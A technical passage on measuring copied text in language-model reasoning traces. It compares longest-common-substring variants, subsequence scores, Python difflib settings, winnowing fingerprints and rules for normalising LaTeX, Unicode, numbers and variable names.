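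A 30-word match is hard to attribute to chance on either estimate, but both texts may be quoting the problem. Such quoting matters more for the longest common substring than for an n-gram count, because the program returns only one passage, and a long restatement of the question can hide a shorter copied step. One remedy is to find long runs of words in the reference that also occur in the problem statement and replace each with a marker that matches nothing. Deleting the runs would join words that were not adjacent.

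### One edit can halve the score

Suppose a model copies a 200-character passage but changes one character in the middle. The longest common substring falls from 200 characters to 100, while the number of matching 8-character runs falls only from 193 to 185. Three evenly spaced changes would reduce the longest common substring to about a quarter of its original length, although a reader might not notice the changes.

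Kociumaka and colleagues regard this as the measure's major disadvantage and say that it makes the longest common substring unsuitable as a measure of similarity. I think that depends on the inference, because a long match is still good evidence that the texts are related, but a short one is poor evidence that they are unrelated. The edited copy of trace A has a longest match of only 8 tokens out of 29, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a stock phrase.

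The most direct fix is to allow a few mismatches. In *Longest common substrings with k mismatches*, Flouri, Giaquinta and colleagues (2014) look for the longest pair of equally long passages that differ in at most k positions. Their program aligns the two texts at every possible offset and scans each alignment, keeping a list of the mismatches in the current passage. When there are more than k, it moves the start of the passage to just after the oldest mismatch. The running time is still proportional to m × r.

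A mismatch budget also makes accidental matches longer, because there are many ways to place the mismatches. The last column below includes this effect in the chance estimate, with p = 0.1.

| Mismatches allowed | Longest match in the edited trace A | Longest accidental match for 8,000 and 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 4 | 29 | 13 |

With four mismatches allowed, the program recovers the whole copy, while the chance baseline only doubles. Allowing a few mismatches therefore looks worthwhile for traces with renamed variables. Singh and colleagues found that allowing none worked best, but they were looking for training data that raises benchmark scores. A lightly edited solution might barely raise a model's score and still be clearly copied.

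The program also saves time by finding an exact match of at least 8 tokens and then extending it. This method would find the edited trace A, which has two such matches, but would miss a copy with a change every seven tokens.

Budgets of this kind handle insertions poorly. If the model writes "so clearly k ≤ 142" instead of "so k ≤ 142", every later token is shifted by one position, and the match ends there. Different spacing in a formula has the same effect.

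### Adding up the runs

Another fix is to add up the lengths of all shared runs that meet some minimum length. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for stopping language models from reproducing copyrighted books, calls this total "accumulated common substrings" and counts non-overlapping runs of at least six words. In the edited trace A, only the two 8-token runs are long enough, so the total is 16 out of 29 tokens.

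This tolerates both substitutions and insertions, but it brings back the choice of n. The result is nearly the same as counting matched tokens at n = 6, and the minimum run length has to suit the length of the texts. He and colleagues cut their texts to 100 words, so at p = 0.1 we would expect about 0.01 accidental six-word matches per comparison. For an 8,000-token trace and a 150-token reference, we would expect 1.2. An earlier version of the measure, in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), counts all runs longer than three words and would pick up more than a hundred accidental matches in the same long trace. A minimum of eight seems safer for long traces.

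Two abbreviations in this literature are ambiguous. "ACS" can mean accumulated common substrings or, as in *Location-Aware Matching Statistics*, average common substring, which averages the length of the longest match over all positions. "LCS" can mean longest common substring or longest common subsequence, which can give very different scores for the same texts.

A third method joins neighbouring runs before deciding which are long enough. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much of a book a model reproduced, allowing for small errors. The program finds the longest shared run of words, then repeats the search in the text to its left and right. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything under 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages of at least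 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count towards either minimum length.

The first pass would join all five runs of the edited trace A into one passage of 25 matched words. The second pass would discard that passage and most worked solutions because they fall below its 100-word minimum, so this minimum, used for books, is unsuitable for reasoning traces. The joining step seems well worth borrowing, since it keeps the single readable passage that a plain total loses. However, the search requires matches to appear in the same order in both texts, so if a model copies the second half of a solution before the first, the program may miss one half.

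### Why not allow gaps everywhere?

The longest common subsequence allows any number of gaps of any size, as long as the shared words stay in the same order. *Plagiarism Detection using ROUGE and WordNet* (2010) illustrates this with the reference "Police killed the gunman". The sentence "Police kill the gunman" shares the subsequence "police the gunman", while "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman".

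ROUGE-L, a widely used score from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), applies this idea to compare automatic summaries with summaries written by people. It can work well for two short texts of similar length. The edited trace A scores 25 out of 29, because each renamed variable removes only one token from the match.

In a long trace, however, scattered words can match almost an entire short reference. Suppose a program searches the trace for the first word of a 150-word solution, then the second, and so on. If each token has probability p = 0.1 of matching the next word, each word takes about 10 tokens to find, and the program would match all 150 in about 1,500 tokens of a trace that copied nothing. Even at p = 0.015, it would match about 120 of them in an 8,000-token trace. These figures assume that every word is equally easy to find, and real solutions contain some rare words that the trace may lack,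 but a score of 80% would still not be evidence of copying.

The same problem is milder for texts of equal length. *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets* proves that, in a simple random model with small p, the expected length is close to $2n\sqrt{p}$. With p = 0.015, two unrelated 1,000-token texts would have a longest common subsequence of about 245 tokens and a longest common substring of about 3.

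Alibaba's Qwen2 team nevertheless filtered its training data with a rule based on the longest common subsequence. For reasoning traces, a subsequence score makes sense only if the program compares the reference with windows of the trace that are not much longer than the reference.

### Characters or words, and what to divide by

A character-level search doesn't require deciding where tokens begin and end, which helps with formulas. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* includes one with a minimum match of 25 characters, or four to five English words. But character matches can stop in the middle of a word. Trace B, the paraphrased copy, shares "+ 3" with the reference at word level, and at character level the match also includes the "w" that begins both "where" and "with". Long numbers also count for more than in a word-level search, as they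 do when a tokeniser splits them into digits.

The chance formula is nearly useless for characters. Assuming about six characters per word and 20 equally common characters, it predicts a longest accidental match of 6 characters for the usual pair of lengths. But two mathematical texts almost always share "the number of", which is 13 characters long. Words are therefore the better default unit, with characters as a second check where the spacing of formulas is unreliable.

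Dividing the length of the longest match by the length of the reference shows how much of the solution the match covers. Ahmed and colleagues do this in a preliminary test, where a single unbroken match must cover at least 60% of the target text. I would also report the raw length, because it helps readers judge whether the match could be due to chance. A five-word hint can score 100% by accident, while a 60-word passage from a 3,000-word solution scores only 2% but is almost certainly not a coincidence.

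### A default setting in Python that hides matches

Many people will calculate this with `SequenceMatcher`, from Python's `difflib` module. Its `autojunk` setting, which is on by default, can make it miss long copied passages. According to the `difflib` documentation, when a sequence has at least 200 items, `SequenceMatcher` treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of the sequence as junk when matching.

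This rule is reasonable for comparing lines of a computer program, but it works badly for characters because most letters of the alphabet each make up more than 1% of ordinary English. The search then has to start from the few rare characters that remain, and it can settle on a short match around one of them and miss a much longer one. In the Python bug tracker issue *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, a user reports that a comparison failed to match a large stretch of nearly identical text. Disabling the rule seems to have solved the problem.

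According to newer documentation for Python's *difflib*, the tool checks only the second text for junk, so swapping the texts can change the result. A 150-word reference in second place is too short to trigger the junk rule. With an 8,000-word trace in second place, any word that occurs more than about 80 times is treated as junk, probably including "the" and "=". Setting `autojunk=False` turns the rule off.

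The tool's `ratio()` score is also unsuitable here, because it divides twice the number of matched items by the combined length of both texts. The documentation suggests that a value over 0.6 means a close match, but a 150-word solution copied whole into an 8,000-word trace would score about 0.04. The `find_longest_match()` method returns the length and position of the longest matching run. It is sensible to test any such program before relying on it, by pasting a known solution into the middle of an unrelated trace and checking that the program finds all of it.

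## When are winnowing fingerprints worth using?

Winnowing finds passages shared between large collections of text without storing all of the text. A program turns every k-gram into a number, called a hash, and keeps a small fraction of the hashes as fingerprints. If two texts have a fingerprint in common, they almost certainly share the k-gram that produced it. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken showed in *Winnowing* (2003) how to choose the fingerprints so that every sufficiently long match is found.

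Winnowing fingerprints are useful when both collections are too large to index in full, for example when someone wants to compare a million traces with one another. Most checks of reasoning traces don't need them.

### How the program chooses fingerprints

The paper's example uses a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", with k-grams of 5 characters and windows of 4 hashes.

1. The program removes whatever should not affect matching, here the spaces, the comma and the capital letter. This leaves "adorunrunrunadorunrun".
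2. It lists the 17 5-grams: "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and so on.
3. It hashes each one. The paper uses made-up values. The first nine are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and 8, and the other eight are 88, 67, 39, 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98.
4. It slides a window along this list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two hashes tie for smallest, it keeps the one further right.

Neighbouring windows usually share their smallest hash, so only five of the 14 add a fingerprint. Positions in the table start at 0.

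| Window starts at | Hashes in the window | Hash kept | Position of that hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 88, 67, 39, 77 | 39 | 11 |
| 12 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | 15 |

The song line begins and ends with "adorunrun", and the first and last rows of the table come from these two copies. Both rows contain the same four hashes, so the program keeps the same fingerprint from each, which is how it detects the repeat.

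Hashing every k-gram from scratch would be slow, because neighbouring k-grams have almost all their characters in common. A rolling hash, which Karp and Rabin introduced for searching text, avoids the repeated work by treating the characters $c_1, \dots, c_k$ as the digits of a number in some base b:

$$H(c_1 \dots c_k) = c_1 b^{k-1} + c_2 b^{k-2} + \dots + c_k$$

To get the next hash, the program subtracts the first digit's contribution, multiplies by b and adds the new digit:

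$$H(c_2 \dots c_{k+1}) = \left(H(c_1 \dots c_k) - c_1 b^{k-1}\right) b + c_{k+1}$$

In base 10 with k = 3, the first hash of the text 31415 is 314, and the next is (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141. Real programs keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number, so the hashes fit in a fixed number of bits. With 50-character k-grams and 64-bit hashes, Schleimer and colleagues found that recomputing each hash from scratch made fingerprinting more than four times slower.

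### Which matches is it certain to find?

Winnowing finds every shared run of at least t = w + k − 1 characters, where k is the length of each k-gram and w is the number of hashes in a window. A run of t characters contains t − k + 1 = w k-grams, which fill exactly one window. Both texts contain the run, so both contain a window with the same hashes in the same order. Winnowing chooses a fingerprint using only the hashes in the window, so it keeps the same one in both texts.

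Winnowing also finds no match shorter than k characters, because it compares only whole k-grams. The exception is a collision, in which two different k-grams have the same hash, but collisions are very rare if the hashes are long enough.

The same argument works if we count words instead of characters. Winnowing is certain to find any shared run of 20 words if it uses windows of 13 hashes on word 8-grams, the length we suggested earlier for worked solutions.

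Winnowing can miss shorter runs. A shared run of exactly 8 words contains a single 8-gram, and winnowing finds it only if the program keeps that 8-gram's hash in both texts, where the surrounding words differ. If the hashes behave like random numbers, this happens only about 9% of the time with windows of 13. The edited copy of trace A, in which the model renamed a variable, has no shared run longer than 8 words, so winnowing would probably miss it. Setting w to 1 would find these runs, but the program would then keep every hash, which removes the benefit of winnowing.

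Choosing k is the same problem as choosing n. Schleimer and colleagues report a sharp threshold for each type of document, based on informal tests with their plagiarism detector. At one value of k, most matches are real copying, but at a slightly smaller value, many obvious false positives appear. I doubt that reasoning traces have such a sharp threshold, since innocent matches in ordinary prose become rarer only gradually as n grows.

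### How much does it keep?

The share of hashes that the program keeps is called the density. On random data it is about 2/(w + 1), and the reason is easy to see from two neighbouring windows, which cover w + 1 hashes between them. Consider where the smallest of these hashes is:

- At the far left, it has just dropped out of the newer window, which must choose another hash.
- At the far right, it has just entered the newer window, which chooses it for the first time.
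- Anywhere else, both windows choose it, so there is no new fingerprint.

Each of the w + 1 positions is equally likely, and two of them produce a new fingerprint. Winnowing therefore keeps about one hash in seven with windows of 13 hashes, and about one in fifty with windows of 100.

Schleimer and colleagues proved that any rule that looks only at the hashes in the window has a density of at least 1.5/(w + 1), if the hashes are random and independent. Two windows that start w + 1 places apart don't overlap, so each needs its own fingerprint. If the second window's fingerprint is at least as far along its window as the first's, a whole window fits between the two fingerprints and needs one too. This happens at least half the time, so there are on average at least 1.5 fingerprints for every w + 1 windows.

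Winnowing keeps a third more than this minimum. Other rules can go below the minimum because neighbouring k-grams overlap, so their hashes are not independent of the text around them. Kille, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *A near-tight lower bound on the density of forward sampling schemes*, list newer rules, designed for DNA sequences, that exploit this overlap. With w = 5 and k = 31, the best of them has a density of 0.226, below the minimum of 1.5/(w + 1) = 0.25.

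They also prove a new lower bound on the share of positions that a rule must select as fingerprints if it never goes back to an earlier position. For w = 100 and k = 50, the bound is about 0.0149, compared with 0.0198 for winnowing. A better rule of this kind could therefore save at most about a quarter of the fingerprints, which is hardly worth the trouble for checking traces.

### Why not use a simpler rule?

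The simplest way to thin out the hashes is to keep every fiftieth one. This fails if both texts are thinned, because adding one character at the start of one text shifts every later position, and two nearly identical texts may then share no fingerprints.

Another rule keeps every hash divisible by some number p. Position no longer matters, so if the program keeps a k-gram in one text, it also keeps it in the other. But a shared passage may contain no such hash. In the song line, the only multiples of 4 are 8 and 88, both from the middle, so the rule with p = 4 would miss the repeated "adorunrun". Another of the paper's figures gives the second hash as 72 instead of 74, and with that value the rule would catch the repeat.

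For a fair comparison, suppose the rule keeps as many hashes as winnowing does. The chance that a given run of t characters contains no fingerprint is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{w+1}\right)^{w} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

when w is large. Winnowing never misses such a run. It is possible to repair the rule by keeping every hash once a gap grows too long, but with w = 100 the repaired version would keep nearly three times as many hashes as winnowing.

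Schleimer and colleagues tested both methods on 500,000 web pages containing about 1.9 billion characters. They used k = 50 and w = 100, so winnowing was certain to find any shared run of 149 characters. Its density was 0.019855, very close to the predicted 0.019802. Keeping the hashes divisible by 50 gave almost the same density, 0.019974, but left one stretch of 29,983 characters with no fingerprints. On random data, the chance of such a long gap at any given place would be less than one in $10^{260}$.

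The cause was repetitive text. Some web pages contain long strings of zeros or the same few characters repeated, and these strings have very few distinct k-grams. If none of the k-grams' hashes is a multiple of 50, the string gets no fingerprints, however long it is. The average fingerprint density doesn't show these gaps.

### What happens when a trace loops?

Reasoning models produce repetitive text too. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, found mass repetition in 0.1% of responses from the reasoning model QwQ. The report also notes that extreme repetition can occur in traces that reach a correct answer, so discarding traces with wrong answers will not remove all the repetition.

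Ordinary winnowing is safe on repetitive text but wasteful. If a trace gets stuck repeating "wait wait wait", every 8-gram is the same, so all the hashes in a window tie for smallest. The program then picks the rightmost hash, which is new in each window, so it keeps nearly all of them.

Robust winnowing changes how the program breaks ties. If the hash chosen in the previous window is still tied for smallest in the current one, the program keeps it. Otherwise it takes the rightmost of the smallest hashes. On a text that repeats one k-gram throughout, this lowers the density from nearly 1 to 1/w. A match of t characters still always produces a shared fingerprint, but its recorded positions in the two texts may be misaligned by up to w − 1.

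The change made little difference to the web pages as a whole, lowering the density from 0.019855 to 0.019829, but it only requires replacing "≤" with "<" in the published code. The corrections on the web page for *Winnowing* are worth reading before using that code, because they list at least two bugs. One can produce a negative array index, and the other makes the program start choosing fingerprints before the first window is full.

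Robust winnowing only helps with short loops. If a trace repeats a 20-word sentence, the repeats are too far apart to tie within a window of 13 hashes, so the program keeps about three fingerprints per repeat. After 200 repeats, it has stored nearly 600 fingerprints, of which about three are distinct. Counting each distinct fingerprint once fixes this. Otherwise, a trace that looped on one copied sentence could rank above a trace that copied a whole solution.

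### Leaving out the problem statement

Some shared text is expected. In 20,000 of the web pages, 82% of fingerprints occurred only once, but one k-gram occurred 3,270 times. The most common k-grams came from menus, legal notices and repetitive strings.

Moss, which uses robust winnowing to detect plagiarism in programming assignments, can ignore such text in two ways. A teacher can supply a "base file", usually the code handed out with the assignment. Moss fingerprints this file and discards any match that involves one of the file's fingerprints. The submission script also has a setting that ignores any passage found in more than a chosen number of programs, 10 by default.

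For reasoning traces, the problem statement is the natural base file, along with any instructions that the prompt repeats for every problem. It is best to store every n-gram of the statement, not just its fingerprints. If a trace quotes half a sentence from the problem, a window at the edge of the quotation includes some of the trace's own words, so the program may select an n-gram from the quotation that it did not select from the statement. That n-gram could then match a reference that quotes the same sentence. Problem statements are short, so storing all their n-grams takes little space.

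*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a dataset for training language models, does something similar when it checks for benchmark questions. It uses search patterns to remove exam instructions and other stock text, then drops from its list any test-set 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training set.

The limit on how many texts may share a passage needs more care. It would help exclude matches on standard notation, which the problem statement may not contain. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wireless communications benchmark with a large collection of scientific papers. One problem had 159 matches across 75 documents, the most of any problem, and the matches the researchers kept for inspection were a standard definition of a graph. The problem came from a paper newer than the collection, so the matches could not have come from that paper.

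But a dataset of traces often has many attempts at each problem. If 16 traces copied the same solution, the copied passage would occur in more than 10 texts, and Moss's default setting would hide it. The program should count how many different problems a passage occurs in, not how many traces.

Even after these exclusions, someone has to read the matching passages. *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the home page of Moss, calls it a misuse to rely solely on the similarity scores.

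### When an exact search is enough

Fingerprints are unnecessary if each trace has a known reference text. An exact comparison of an 8,000-word trace with a 150-word solution is fast, and it finds the 8-word runs that winnowing would probably miss. A dataset of 285,500 problems, like Tang and colleagues', needs only one of these small comparisons per problem. The comparisons are independent, so a program can run many at once.

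A search across collections is necessary when nobody knows which reference a trace might have copied, perhaps because the model could look up solutions or had seen them in training. Often one collection is much smaller than the other, so the program can index every n-gram in the smaller one and look up each n-gram from the larger one in that index. Li and colleagues used this method to check 12.9 billion 13-grams from the scientific papers against about 311,000 distinct 13-grams from their 4,027 problems. The job ran on one workstation and used only about 6 GB of memory, because memory use depends on the size of the smaller collection, not the larger one.

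The smaller collection can be large before this becomes difficult. If all 285,500 problems had 150-word solutions, they would contain about 41 million 8-grams. At 16 bytes for each hash and its location, the raw data would take about 650 MB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

A program can also save time by checking only some of the n-grams in the larger collection. The decontamination tool in *Olmo 3* holds all the benchmark n-grams in memory and checks a sample of the training data's n-grams against them. When one matches, the tool checks the n-grams to its left and right until too many fail to match. This lets it follow a copied passage through small edits, which winnowing alone cannot do.

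If the index holds every 8-gram in the reference text, looking up every thirteenth 8-gram in a trace is certain to find any shared run of 20 words, because such a run contains 13 consecutive 8-grams. Winnowing gives the same guarantee but needs about twice as many lookups. It has an advantage only when the program has to sample 8-grams from both the reference text and the trace.

Winnowing fingerprints are worth using when both collections are huge. A million traces of 8,000 words contain about 8 billion 8-grams, which would take roughly 128 GB at 16 bytes each. Winnowing with windows of 13 hashes reduces this to about 18 GB, and a program can then find passages that any two traces share without comparing all 500 billion pairs. An exact search may still be possible if an index already exists. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers exact searches of 45.6 TB of text through a compressed index.

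The index and the new traces don't need the same window size. If a program builds its index with windows of 13, it can fingerprint new traces with larger windows, and every fingerprint it chooses will be one that the smaller windows would also have chosen. A quick first pass with larger windows needs fewer lookups, but it is only certain to find longer matches.

Fingerprints measure match length poorly. A shared run of 20 words may produce only one fingerprint, covering 8 of those words. Moss joins neighbouring fingerprints into longer matches, but Schleimer and colleagues say that this usually loses some text at both ends. They suggest using fingerprints to find similar pairs, then running an exact search, such as one based on a suffix tree, on those pairs. For reasoning traces, any reported coverage figure or match length should come from the exact search.

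## How should whitespace, LaTeX and numbers be normalised?

An exact search finds a copied passage only if it is typed the same way in both texts. Trace A, the near-perfect copy from the counting problem, repeats the reference word for word, but splitting the two raw texts at spaces yields no 8-gram in common. Normalisation rewrites both texts in one form before the comparison. It should remove differences in typing and keep differences in mathematics, and most of its failures come from treating one kind as the other.

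The table shows how each step changes the match between the reference and trace A. Each row includes the steps above it, and the second column counts the positions where both texts have the same token.

| Step | Matching tokens | Longest run | 8-gram coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 15 of 29 | 6 | 0% |
| Unicode form | 15 | 6 | 0% |
| Case | 15 | 6 | 0% |
| Whitespace | 15 | 6 | 0% |
| Mathematics delimiters | 24 | 8 | 5% |
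| Spacing and sizing commands | 24 | 8 | 5% |
| Equivalent commands | 24 | 8 | 5% |
| LaTeX and Unicode symbols | 28 | 15 | 64% |
| Multi-line environments | 28 | 15 | 64% |
| Thousands separators | 29 | 29 | 100% |

Three steps account for the whole improvement: deleting the dollar signs, turning `\leq` and `\geq` into ≤ and ≥, and rewriting `1{,}000` as 1000. These steps depend on each other, so coverage stays at 0% if a program converts the symbols but leaves the dollar signs. The other steps make no difference here because the two texts already match on those points, but other pairs will need them.

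### Characters, case and spaces

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, often has several codes for what looks like the same text. Its NFKC normalisation replaces most of these variants with plain characters, so an italic 𝑥 becomes an ordinary x.

NFKC also turns x² into x2 and 10³ into 103, which is a different number. The character ½ becomes 1⁄2, so 2½ turns into 21⁄2. A program can avoid these errors by rewriting superscripts as `^2` and putting a space before fraction characters, then applying NFKC. The minus sign needs its own rule because NFKC does not convert the true minus sign in 997 − 3 to the hyphen that most people type.

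A milder form, NFC, merges only different encodings of the same character, so it leaves x² unchanged. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026), which tests programs that read text and formulas from page images, uses NFC for its text comparisons.

Lowercasing helps match a sentence that was copied into the middle of another one. But capitals carry meaning in mathematics, and lowercasing turns "Let N = 2n + 1" into "let n = 2n + 1" and `\Delta` into `\delta`. It is safer to lowercase ordinary words and leave single letters and LaTeX commands as they are.

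Collapsing repeated spaces and line breaks is easy. Spacing inside LaTeX formulas is harder to normalise. *TeXBLEU* (2024) notes that it is often inconsistent, and most spaces have no effect on the printed formula. One solution is to put a space on each side of every operator, so that "7k+3" and "7k + 3" both give three tokens. Another is to delete all spaces and compare characters. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and also removed symbols. The first solution keeps words as the unit of comparison, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

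### LaTeX commands

LaTeX marks a formula with single dollar signs, double dollar signs, `\(` and `\)`, or `\[` and `\]`. *A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a website that has to convert between these styles, because its formula recognition service can return one while its display software expects another. A matching program can delete all of these delimiters. Using them to identify formulas can cause errors, since in "costs `$5` and sells for `$7`" the text between the dollar signs is "5 and sells for".

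Many LaTeX commands affect only the appearance of a formula. The scoring rules in the OCR comparison drop `\left`, `\right`, `\displaystyle` and similar commands, and remove font commands such as `\mathrm` while keeping the text inside them. A program must match whole command names, because deleting the characters `\left` wherever they occur would turn `\leftarrow` into "arrow". It can delete the thin space `\,`, which people use inside numbers, but should replace `\quad` with an ordinary space because it usually separates two formulas.

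A missing normalisation rule can affect one model more than another. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, trained a model to reason more briefly and compared it with the original. The answer checker rejected eight of the new model's correct choices because they were wrapped in `\text{}`, and none of the original's. Eight answers out of 8,983 hardly matter there, but the same problem could distort a comparison of copying rates between two models that format their output differently.

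Some LaTeX commands are synonyms. The OCR comparison treats `\dfrac` as `\frac` and `\le` as `\leq`, and it removes braces around single tokens, so `\frac{2}{x}` and `\dfrac 2x` become identical. *Translating Math Formula Images to LaTeX Sequences Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that an author may write a subscript before or after a superscript without changing the formula. A program can remove this difference by always putting the subscript first.

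No list of LaTeX synonyms will be complete, which *Image Over Text* (2024) attributes to the size of LaTeX's symbol library and the many extension packages. It describes a correctly recognised formula that scored only 0.449 on BLEU, an n-gram metric on which a perfect match scores 1, because its LaTeX differed from the reference. In another example, a wrong formula scored higher.

A program can instead parse each formula and rewrite it in a standard form. *PP-FormulaNet* (2025) does this with KaTeX, a program that displays LaTeX on web pages, after replacing authors' private abbreviations such as `\eps` with standard commands. But parsers can fail badly on text that is not quite LaTeX. In *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026), automatic conversion covered 82% of a mathematical knowledge base, and 195 entries needed correction by hand. One parser had read the word "minute" as a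 product of six variables. Reasoning traces mix prose with half-finished formulas, so a list of replacements is probably safer. A program that does use a parser should keep the original text wherever parsing fails.

The commands `\cdot` and `\times` are only sometimes equivalent. Both can mean multiplication of numbers, but between vectors `\cdot` denotes the dot product and `\times` the cross product, and in "a 3 × 4 matrix" the symbol separates the dimensions. The OCR comparison's list of synonyms does not treat the two commands as equivalent.

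Normalisation can also go too far in treating formulas as equivalent. *SLMJury* (2026) checks answers partly by algebra, so $x^2+2x+1$ and $(x+1)^2$ count as equal. That is right for marking answers, but it removes evidence needed to detect copying. If the reference has the factored form and the trace has the expanded one, the trace has not repeated that line verbatim.

### Symbols and multi-line formulas

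Models often write formulas in a mixture of LaTeX, Unicode and plain text, so `\leq`, ≤ and `<=` can all appear in the same dataset. A program needs a table that maps each set of equivalent forms to one symbol, and it doesn't matter which. The same table can cover `\alpha` and α, or `->` and →.

Fractions are harder because, as *MathBridge* (2024) notes, n-gram scores count `\frac` and "/" as a mismatch even though they mean the same thing. Rewriting `\frac{a+b}{c}` as "a+b/c" would change its meaning, so the program has to add brackets and write "(a+b)/c".

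LaTeX authors often spread a calculation over several lines with an environment such as `align`, which uses `&` to line up the equals signs and `\\` to end each line. A model may write the same calculation on one line. Replacing both marks with spaces turns `a &= b \\ &= c` into `a = b = c`, which matches the one-line version.

In a LaTeX matrix, `&` separates columns and `\\` separates rows. Removing these marks makes a 2 × 2 matrix with entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 look the same as a single row of those numbers. The OCR comparison removes layout environments but tests the effect of normalising matrices separately.

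### What deleting symbols destroys

The simplest way to handle all this notation is to delete everything except letters and digits. In their main check for benchmark problems in training data, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*) apply NFKC normalisation, lowercase the text and keep only runs of letters, digits and underscores.

Under this rule, $x^2+1$ and $x^2-1$ both become "x 2 1". The rule can also give different results for two versions of the same formula. `x^2+1` becomes "x 2 1", but x²+1 becomes "x2 1" because NFKC has already turned x² into x2.

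The rule would also miss trace A, because it turns `\leq` in the reference into the word "leq" but deletes the ≤ in the trace. The longest shared run is then seven tokens, "142 and there are 143 such integers", and the check requires 13. This matters less for the descriptions of computer tasks that Zou and colleagues compare, but it would be a serious fault in a check of mathematical traces.

Deleting punctuation can also change the meaning of mathematical text. Without full stops and commas, 3.5 becomes 35 and the point (2,3) becomes (23), and without exclamation marks, n! becomes n. A program can avoid most of these errors by removing a full stop or comma only when a space or the end of the text follows it, and by keeping all other punctuation in formulas.

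Removing common words can also remove mathematical meaning. *MixtureVitae* deletes a list of English stop words before it builds 13-grams, so that matches depend on the more informative words. A typical list would remove eight of the 29 tokens in the reference ("with", "we", "have", "so", "and", "there", "are" and "such"), and a 13-gram would then span about 18 tokens of the original. But typical lists also include "not", so "p is not prime" would match "p is prime". Many include "a" and "i", which are common variable names.

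These losses matter most in short runs made up mainly of formulas, and less in long runs of prose. If twenty words match and only a plus sign has become a minus sign, the passage is probably a copy with an error, and deleting the signs helps to find it.

### Numbers

One thousand can appear as 1000, 1,000, `1{,}000` or `1\,000`. The version with braces is unambiguous, because LaTeX authors use them to prevent a space after the comma. A reasonable rule for ordinary commas is to delete them when exactly three digits follow, but this turns a list without spaces, such as "k = 141,142,143", into the single number 141142143. Some languages use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the rule has to suit the language.

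A check for copying should merge `\frac{1}{2}` and 1/2, which are the same expression typed differently. Changing 1/2 to 0.5 is a choice about how to present a calculation, so merging these two forms belongs in a more aggressive version of the normalisation. Lorup's answer checker treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. SLMJury calculates the value of each fraction and accepts differences up to $10^{-9}$, which would match 1/2 with 0.5 but not 1/3 with 0.333.

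How numbers are split into tokens also affects the match. The OCR comparison gives each digit its own token, which is sensible for scoring a formula because a wrong digit then counts as only one wrong token. If a copying check did the same, the reference would grow from 29 tokens to 40, 17 of them digits. As with the 12-digit number discussed earlier, a product such as 123456 × 7890123 could then fill a 13-gram by itself.

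*Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026) describes a tokeniser that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the right. It splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, the same groups as in 1,234,567. Splitting from the left would give 123, 456 and 7, none of which match those groups. For a copying check, the simplest choice is to keep each number as one token.

Clean-up rules written for prose can delete numbers. *Institutional Books* (2026) removes page numbers from scanned books by deleting short, mostly numeric lines near the top and bottom of each page. In a book full of multiplication tables, this removed an average of 8.7 supposed page numbers per page. Traces often put a result such as 143 on its own line, so a similar rule could remove the numbers a reviewer wants to see.

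### Should placeholders replace numbers and variables?

A model may copy the template of a solution and change the values. Suppose the prompt contains the reference for the counting problem, but the question asks how many positive integers up to 2000 leave remainder 5 when divided by 9. The model writes:

> Write n = 9k + 5 with k ≥ 0. Since n ≤ 2000, we have 9k ≤ 1995, so k ≤ 221, and there are 222 such integers.

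Every number except 0 has changed. The longest run shared with the reference is seven tokens, so coverage at n = 8 is 0%. Replacing every number with the placeholder `#` raises coverage to 100%.

The same placeholder makes routine algebra look copied. Here are two unrelated exercises:

> 2x + 3 = 11, so 2x = 8, so x = 4.
>
> 5x + 1 = 16, so 5x = 15, so x = 3.

With the numbers masked, both become the same run of 13 tokens, which is long enough to count as a match under the 13-word rules that many contamination studies use. Masking also discards the most specific evidence in a solution, because a run that contains 997 and 142 is much more informative than one that contains two placeholders.

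Masking has to cover number words such as "three" as well as digits. *ReverseMath* (2026), which creates new problems by hiding a number in an existing one, searches for both, using a list of number words up to 100. In a trace, such a list would also mask the "one" in "one can show".

The same choice arises for variables. Early versions of Moss, which detects copying in programming assignments, used a method similar to parameterised matching, in which two passages match if consistently renaming variables makes them identical. Schleimer and colleagues found that replacing every variable with a single constant and raising k by 1 worked just as well. They suggest that a very simple use of a document's meaning, combined with a slightly longer match, can often replace a sophisticated method. They report no formal test, and their experience is mainly with computer programs.

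In the copy of trace A that renames k to j, replacing each variable with `V` raises coverage at n = 8 from 9% to 100%. But it also turns x + y = x and x + x = y into the same formula.

Numbered placeholders would distinguish those two. *Caliper* (2026), which hides variable names in questions about cause and effect, numbers its placeholders in order of first appearance and replaces the longest names first, so that part of a long name is not mistaken for a shorter one. But in a long trace, if the model introduces one extra variable before it starts copying, every later placeholder has a different number from its counterpart in the reference. To prevent this, the numbering would have to restart within each n-gram, a complication that the single constant avoids.

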